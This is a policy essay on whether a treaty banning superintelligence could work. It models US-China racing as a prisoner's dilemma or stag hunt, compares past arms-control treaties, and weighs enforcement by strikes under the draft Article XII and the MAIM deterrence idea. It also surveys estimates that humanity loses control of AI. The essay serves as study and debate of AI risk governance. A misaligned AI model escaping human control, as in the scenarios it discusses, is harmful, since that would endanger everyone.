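The payoffs are invented, and the 7% threshold depends on them. It falls to about 1% if losing control counts as −100. The overall pattern depends less on the exact payoffs. Two governments with the same weapons, chips and dislike of each other face a prisoner's dilemma if they think the winner will stay in control of its AI, and a stag hunt if they think the danger of losing control is large enough.

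The table also suggests that a government more worried about the risk can accept somewhat weaker inspections. A government that puts the risk at 10% needs to be 82% sure that its rival will comply before it stops, which probably requires intrusive monitoring. At 20%, it can stop even if it thinks its rival is slightly less likely than not to comply.

Both governments have to be afraid, though. If Washington puts the risk of extinction at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%, Beijing will race, and Washington, expecting this, will race too. In the subtitle of his September essay, Smith calls for making China "properly scared" too.

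In this model, stopping alone makes sense only if a second racer adds a lot of danger. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20% with one country racing. If a second racer raises that chance above a third, a country does better to stop even when its rival won't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

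### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known argument for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", and feared that if China built it first, an authoritarian government could make its rule permanent. Dario Amodei gives a similar reason for not stopping.

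Aschenbrenner took misalignment seriously and saw it as a further reason to be ahead. In his view, a country with a healthy lead can use part of it for safety work at the critical moment, whereas one level with its rival can't risk a pause. He thought the United States could also use its lead to set the terms of an international safety regime.

This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants the United States to stop first. But a seven-month lead allows a pause of at most seven months, far short of the many years Lifland expects alignment to take, and the lead can be used only once. The plan also needs leaders willing to use the lead to pause when the time comes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern for alignment. They quote President Trump's summary,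 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

They have other doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan, which would require China to do nothing while the United States built a superintelligence, then either accept American terms or be overpowered with tolerable harm. They also worry that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in Washington.

The lead might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a very advanced AI might overwhelm a country using today's systems, but a rival only slightly behind would have a system nearly as good. Armies also depend on large numbers of physical weapons, which factories take time to build. And a rival could steal the leading model. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies reach about level two or three, and only level five would stop the most determined state.

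Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly can reply that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that development at that speed would also make it more likely that nobody, including the leader, stays in control. That will persuade people who think alignment is hard, but anyone who thinks it manageable will still want to win. The argument about the lead therefore depends again on the value of *p*.

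### What China has said

Rendall and colleagues argue that China isn't visibly racing to superintelligence. Its public statements don't present AI as such a race, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They say the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them. Both descriptions can be true, because companies can compete hard without a government directing them toward superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do want to build it. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the ultimate goal in September 2025.

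Chinese officials have been willing to talk about AI risk. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver shouldn't accelerate without being sure of the brakes. The following month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together. Some leading researchers have gone further. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

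The Chinese government hasn't endorsed anything like that. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, set out its position to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu asked countries to avoid an arms race in military AI and keep final decisions in human hands. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed. Xinhua's account doesn't mention superintelligence or a halt.

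Parts of the speech would be hard to reconcile with a ban. Fu encouraged open-source AI, whereas MIRI wants developers to stop publishing new frontier models. Fu also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticized exclusive "small circles" of states, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls. MIRI's Executive Council would start with two members, though China would be one of them.

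Beijing has another reason to be wary of a ban. If everyone stopped training today but went on using existing models, the United States would have the better ones for as long as the treaty lasted. The Soviet Union faced a similar offer in 1946, when the American Baruch Plan proposed international control of atomic energy but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

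Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting a ceiling that China was allowed to reach, as Plan A would. American companies would then lose their lead, so the people who care most about staying ahead would have to accept the outcome they feared from a ban. The concession is easier to justify if the ceiling is safely below superintelligence, because the lost lead would then be commercial and perhaps military, but not decisive.

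### Three days at the United Nations

Fu's speech came in the same week as the 22-country declaration on human control and Trump's rejection of any international scheme. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls.

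On Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. These steps are useful, but none would stop a company from training a more capable model.

In late 2026 China was asking for a global framework of some kind, and the United States was refusing one. That refusal is at least as large an obstacle to a treaty as anything China said. A treaty needs both countries, and the UN could not impose a ban on either because each has a veto in the Security Council. Nobody knows whether China would accept real limits, because no American government has offered them.

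Rival states might make smaller agreements first. Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on safety, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods would likewise help even if both countries kept building.

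### Four treaties that tried to prohibit something

Governments have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. Success depended mainly on whether members could check one another and how much they wanted the technology.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the precedent that best supports opponents of a ban. It opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed, then within about two years set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons program behind a civilian front that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

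Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention was hard to verify because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. AI poses a similar problem, since the same data center can serve customers or train a model. But a frontier training run would be harder to hide, because it still needs thousands of chips and a large power supply, while germs need only a small laboratory. A convention on AI could also include inspections from the start. However, states would have less motive to give up AI. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because its generals saw little use for them, whereas generals see a great deal of use for AI.

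The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how inspections can strengthen a treaty. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors visit both. In 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. The convention also lets a huge commercial industry keep operating under inspection, and people who want ordinary AI treated separately from frontier AI favor the same arrangement for it. Members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

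Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. The treaty survived because a hidden stock of nerve gas doesn't let one country dominate the others. A country with a hidden superintelligence might be able to, so an AI treaty would need monitoring that detects nearly every serious violation early.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combines inspections with help for members' civilian nuclear power. Many members also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Frontier AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on scarce equipment. The countries leading in AI could also offer others cheap access to existing models if they agree not to develop frontier AI.

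However, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their bombs while other countries did without. It is therefore a poor guide to the hardest part of banning superintelligence, which is getting the two leading countries to give up the technology themselves. Countries could also leave a ban. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A country that left an AI treaty with its data centers intact might need only months to build what the treaty had banned.

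The most successful of the four is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the UN has ratified it. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and they found substitutes. Richer members paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that someone was releasing a banned gas, CFC-11. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

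Nobody can detect a training run by sampling the atmosphere, as they can with CFCs, but even fewer companies make AI chips than made CFCs, and governments could use trade in the same way. Aguirre wants every country to shut AI companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. That would hurt a company that sells worldwide but matter much less to a secret government project. The larger difference is that refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, and existing or narrow AI could do much of what businesses want, but a government that believes it can control a superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals has no substitute for one.

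## Whether enforcing a ban could lead to war

Supporters of a ban think a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so they need the ban to hold everywhere. Some government may refuse to stop, and sanctions might not change its mind. North Korea has kept making nuclear weapons under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. The next step after sanctions is force, and the countries best placed to build superintelligence already have nuclear weapons. Opponents therefore argue that enforcing a ban would risk nuclear war, which everyone knows is possible, to prevent a catastrophe that may never come.

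The risk of war is an objection to international enforcement. Under a purely domestic law, like the American and British bills, a country can send an executive to prison without threatening anyone abroad.

### Air strikes on data centers

In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky largely accepted that enforcing a ban could lead to war. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and he called instead for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

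Vice ran a news story headlined *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Two days after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant a conventional attack, even on a country that had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. The risk of nuclear war would come from that retaliation.

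The clarification corrects the headline, but the objection remains, because a nuclear war would be just as bad if the other side started it. Yudkowsky answered that countries should announce well in advance what they would attack. If Russia expected the allies to back down and they didn't, both sides could end up in a war that neither had planned. He agreed that threatening a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, and he did not expect any government to adopt his proposal.

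Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but the case for a strike doesn't need that much confidence. Suppose a leader thinks a data center has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and that bombing it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity. Then:

expected deaths if the site is left alone = 0.1 × 8.2 billion = 820 million

expected deaths from bombing it = 0.05 × ¼ × 8.2 billion ≈ 100 million

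Bombing looks better unless the leader puts the chance of extinction below 1.25%. But the calculation assumes that one strike ends the danger for good. If the owner rebuilds underground, the attacker has risked nuclear war and still faces most of the original threat. The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so a country could be bombed because of a foreign leader's guess.

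### What Article XII allows

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues turns the idea into a legal procedure. Any member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other group is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. The target doesn't have to be a member.

The acting state should first try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. It must also state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

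Other articles are meant to settle disputes before anyone reaches that point. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and its accuser can ask for a short-notice inspection. Members also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that follows the rules.

Many treaties omit all this, but Scher and colleagues included it because they think the treaty works only if potential violators know what to expect, and because written limits make the power harder to abuse. Both are good reasons, but the limits are weaker than they look.

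First, a state may skip sanctions in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". On the earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days. Sanctions usually take years to change a government's policy, if they change it at all, so this exception could easily cover most serious cases.

The review is also weak because it happens after the attack. The Executive Council decides whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but according to MIRI's summary, it acts by unanimous consensus. As one of the council's first two members, the United States could bomb a data center in a third country and then block any finding against itself.

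An earlier version of the treaty handles this better. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the council 15 seats. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have one, but none would have a veto, so the other members could outvote the attacker.

The earlier draft also has a troubling provision, which presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft allows, so a country that trained a similar model without permission could become a lawful target under the treaty. The rule of proportionality ought to prevent an air strike over a model like that, but the country would have to trust its rivals to apply the rule.

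Finally, the promise not to retaliate binds only members. The countries most likely to face a strike are those that never joined or have left, and under the earlier draft a state remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws. Such a country would look to the UN Charter instead. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 to justify a strike, but that right applies to an armed attack, and only a very broad reading would count a training run as one. The Security Council could authorize force, but any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution.

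### How a strike could become a war

The attacker might have the wrong building. Suppose analysts study 1,000 suspicious sites, one of which really hides an illegal cluster. Their methods catch a real site 90% of the time and wrongly flag 1% of the innocent ones, so they will flag about ten innocent buildings. Then:

chance that a flagged building is the real one = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the chance to about 89%. Inspections can provide that check, but a country outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors. Governments have attacked on bad evidence before. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because US officials believed it was making a nerve gas ingredient. Many experts later doubted the evidence, and the factory had made much of the country's medicine.

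The target might also mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger attack. Its military may run communications from the data center under attack or rely on the same power grid. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter monitoring of military and intelligence facilities, which would make the treaty easier for governments to accept but leave outsiders less sure what those facilities do. If a nuclear power's computers failed while missiles were approaching, its generals would have only minutes to decide whether the attacker was trying to disable its nuclear forces.

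Even if both leaders want restraint, their subordinates may not cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a remark from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. At the height of the crisis in 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

A country that understands the strike perfectly may still retaliate. The obvious targets are the attacker's own data centers, which are large, hard to defend and full of equipment that would take years to replace. In March 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost cloud services. Those attacks were unrelated to a ban on AI, but they show that data centers are already wartime targets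 and that an exchange of strikes would harm ordinary businesses.

The threat of a strike could also make an AI project more dangerous by causing its developer to rush. If a government expects an attack in two months but needs three to finish training, it has a reason to cut a month from the schedule, and safety testing is an obvious place to cut.

More warning time would reduce several of these dangers. Scher and colleagues note that if governments destroyed existing AI chips and closed the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time for inspections and sanctions. They propose keeping the chips because they think inspectors can monitor them and people benefit from using them. Keeping the chips protects ordinary AI investment but leaves less time to settle a crisis without force.

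### The danger of war without a ban

Supporters of a ban reply that a race could lead to the same strikes for a different reason. If a government believes its rival is about to gain permanent military superiority, it may attack while it still can. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing such threats have sometimes launched preventive wars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such an attack is especially likely if the leading country can't convincingly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others.

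*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a policy around this danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They expect that rivals would sabotage any country making an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and that each country, knowing this, would hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

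The sabotage would follow a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. A country spies on its rival's AI projects.
2. It sabotages them secretly, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run.
3. It openly attacks data centers or their power supplies with cyber weapons.
4. It bombs them.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to keep a dispute from escalating by accident. Governments would tell one another how they would respond to particular activities, build data centers far from cities, and allow some inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of such responses.

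In nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because each knows the other can destroy its cities in return. MAIM's threat is instead to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so deterrence depends on noticing the project in time and being able to do enough damage.

### Red lines, visibility and credibility

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but it doubts that MAIM would be stable. One problem is where to draw the red line, because AI development has no single event that other countries can detect, as they can a nuclear test. Models improve in many small steps, and a company's agents might do a little of its research one year and most of it the next. If China regarded automated AI research as a bid for dominance, American companies might cross its red line without any decision by the US government.

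The crucial progress may also be invisible. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's designers acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether governments would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Satellites can detect a large data center but not a better training method. Without that information, a nervous government might attack a project years from success, or a confident one might wait too long.

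The threat may not be credible either, because an attack may not stop the work. Bombing a data center destroys the chips but not the researchers' knowledge, and copies of a finished model may exist elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could permanently halt progress, since they expect better methods to eventually make large data centers unnecessary. They also note that even in wartime, states with strong cyber forces have carried out few severely damaging cyberattacks. If AI systems become very good at fixing security flaws, governments could lose cyberattacks as an option and have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles.

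In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's project as an imminent threat to their survival, so the practical task is to make those threats less dangerous. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments can simply choose to avoid deterrence. It is less persuasive as evidence that deterrence will work, because rivals can have good reason to threaten each other and still misjudge what would provoke sabotage.

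Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in the RAND Corporation paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. An enemy has less reason to attack data centers if the attack won't achieve much. But the same resilience would weaken MAIM's threats and make a ban harder to enforce against a country that later broke it.

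A treaty would address some of these problems better than MAIM does. It would give every member the same written limits, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, and a way to request an inspection before choosing sabotage. Governments could still disagree about whether someone had exceeded a limit, but they would know what the limit was. The threat of force would remain, and research that needs few chips would still be hard to detect.

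### What three attacks achieved

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents for Protective Actions, and Yudkowsky cites Israel's attack on Osirak. All three damaged their targets, but the longer-term results were mixed.

In June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and no wider war followed. The United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning the attack.

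Yudkowsky thinks that without Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded nearly the opposite in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to use the reactor for a bomb. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret program to enrich uranium, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that program. The raid stopped the reactor, but it probably made Iraq more determined to get a bomb and better at hiding the work.

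The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It seems to have wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. The worm also spread to computers far from Natanz.

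Stuxnet killed nobody, and Iran didn't start a war over it. But Iran invested more in its own hackers, and American officials later blamed it for cyberattacks on US banks and for one in 2012 that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet is the best precedent for the lower steps of the ladder because its secrecy let both sides avoid a public confrontation.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites, air defenses and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

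An early American intelligence estimate was that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. After Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, outsiders knew less about what remained of the program, and the inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, which began a larger war.

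AI projects would be easier targets in some ways. A frontier data center can't easily move, needs constant power and cooling, and usually stands above ground. If the coalition controlled the supply of chips, the owner might be unable to replace those it lost, so a strike could cause a longer delay than any of these three strikes did. But the coalition would have to attack before somebody copied the finished model to another site. Iraq's and Iran's behavior also suggests that a country that expected a strike would build its next data center underground and expel the inspectors.

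None of the three targets had nuclear weapons. Governments have been more cautious when the target could retaliate severely. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor but chose to negotiate, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. In 1969 Soviet officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but held back.

Conventional attacks on nuclear powers don't always lead to nuclear war, though. India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases in May 2025, and the following month Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither conflict became nuclear. These cases suggest that a single strike on a data center probably wouldn't lead to nuclear retaliation. But we can't infer much from them about how a country would respond if it thought the strike would take away its last chance to avoid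 permanent domination.

### Comparing the risks

The risk of war under a ban should be compared with the risk if there is no agreement. That comparison depends heavily on whether the most powerful countries accept the ban or have others impose it on them.

The chance of an attack on a nuclear power has two parts, the chance that its AI work alarms other countries enough to consider one, and the chance that they go through with it. Here are some invented figures:

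| Policy | A nuclear power's work causes serious alarm | Others then attack | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed ban | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Imposed ban | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| No ban | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The middle column is higher under either ban because the countries enforcing it have promised to act. The two bans differ only in the first column. With these figures, an agreed ban is safer than no ban as long as the chance of serious alarm stays below 12%. Good inspections help keep it below that level by exposing violations early and clearing innocent countries. An imposed ban does badly because it starts with a country that has already refused to stop.

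Nobody knows the real figures, and experts disagree even about narrower comparisons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether a race or a deterrence regime like MAIM carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. An agreed ban could also become an imposed one if a major power left. To prevent this, the draft on the book's website would require 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of the departing country's AI chips. A government that leaves because it wants superintelligence is unlikely to give them up.

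The risk of war depends as much on which countries refuse to join the ban as on how many do. Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal but no advanced chip industry, so if the United States and China both joined, the coalition could probably hold Russia back for some years by withholding chips, without bombing anything.

China is different because it makes some of its own chips and already has large data centers. Imposing a ban on it by force would mean attacking a nuclear power over a technology it may consider essential to its survival. The same is true of the United States. The risk of war is strong enough reason to rule out air strikes against either country except in the most extreme emergency, so a workable ban needs the consent of both from the start.

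## How large the risk must be to justify the cost

Even a ban that rival states accepted would slow growth, delay some medical advances and perhaps add to the danger of war. Whether a ban would be worth these harms depends heavily on how likely extinction is without one, and estimates range from almost zero to almost certain.

### Estimates from 0.01% to 99.9%

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom from well-known people in the field. Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, Vitalik Buterin at 10%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Elon Musk at 10% to 30%, Dan Hendrycks above 80%, Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated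 slowdown.

Some of these estimates cover more than extinction. The list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, but that was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future soon after building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die at 20%. Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% also includes catastrophes short of extinction.

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. One group of 1,321 respondents were all asked the same question, how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median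 answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Other respondents saw slightly different wordings. The median was again 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, but 10% when it covered only disasters caused by losing control of AI. The higher figure makes little sense, since losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

Wording can matter far more than that. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a 2023 study in which people saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then estimated extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. But the FAQ says that nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

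Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American that many of its questions took a doomer's perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). In a different survey that let researchers name any worry, only 3% chose existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about the misuse of AI today.

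Frightened researchers don't seem to have skewed the 2023 survey by replying more often. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This eases the concern about bias, but it is less reassuring about the respondents' expertise. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median between 40% and 60% before the event began.

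People with good forecasting records tend to give lower estimates of the risk. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. But the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

In the newest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models probably learned the answer from text that includes the surveys of people.

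These estimates are weak evidence for any particular probability of extinction. They show that concern about extinction extends beyond a few campaigners, but they vary so widely that most must be badly wrong. They also differ slightly from the figure needed to judge a ban, which is the chance of extinction without one. A researcher who expects governments to step in will give a lower figure than that. Williams's estimate does assume there is no ban, but it is one person's guess.

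### A test for a ban

A rough cost-benefit test needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance of extinction without a ban
- *s*, the share of that chance a ban would remove
- *w*, the chance of a comparable catastrophe, such as nuclear war, that the ban would add
- *b*, the ban's other costs, as a fraction of what extinction would destroy

The ban is worthwhile if:

*s* × *p* − *w* > *b*

Suppose a ban halves the risk, *p*, but adds a 1% chance of catastrophe. Someone who believes *p* is 10% should expect the ban to remove 5 percentage points of risk and add 1, a net reduction of 4 points to weigh against its other drawbacks. If they believe *p* is 1%, they should expect it to remove only half a point and add 1, which makes the ban harmful even before counting its effect on the economy.

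| Ban | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 10% of the risk, adds 1% | −0.9 | 0 | +4 |
| Removes 50%, adds 1% | −0.5 | +4 | +24 |
| Removes 90%, adds 1% | −0.1 | +8 | +44 |
| Removes 50%, adds 0.1% | +0.4 | +4.9 | +24.9 |
| Removes 50%, adds 5% | −4.5 | 0 | +20 |

*Percentage points gained before other costs*

Which input matters most depends on the initial estimate of extinction risk, *p*. At *p* = 1%, it is the danger the ban itself adds, since even a nearly perfect ban isn't justified if it adds a 1% chance of catastrophe. People who think extinction is unlikely should therefore care most about whether a ban could lead to war. At 50%, the result depends almost entirely on whether the ban works, so enforcement should matter most to people who expect extinction.

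A *w* of 1% is probably pessimistic for a ban that the great powers accept. Take the invented figures used earlier for war, in which imposing a ban by force raises the chance of an attack on a nuclear power from 6% to 25%. If one attack in 20 starts a nuclear war, and that war kills a quarter of humanity, then:

*w* = (0.25 − 0.06) × 0.05 × ¼ ≈ 0.24%

With an agreed ban the chance of an attack falls, so *w* is below zero.

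The value of *s* could also be negative, meaning a ban would make things worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause might backfire. It might push the work toward less scrupulous developers or armies. It might also come too early, look pointless and make people less willing to accept another pause later. Someone who thinks *p* is 50% has the most to lose from such a ban.

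### What faster growth is worth

The largest item in *b* is whatever good a superintelligence would have done. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Both numbers are made up. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of using the AI is worthwhile if:

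yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

At first that is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should use the AI. But as they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

How soon people stop running the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People keep the AI running for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. People stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, they accept a total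 risk of about 2%.

The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12%, and nobody should switch the AI on at any of these values of γ.

Jones then changes the model so that all the danger comes at once, when people first adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction people should accept.

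| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In Jones's model with γ at 2, infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7%, because an average American already gets 6 units of wellbeing a year and no amount of money can raise that above 7. Ordinary growth would also eventually supply part of the extra unit. Jones finds a γ of 1 or below unappealing, because people would then accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption.

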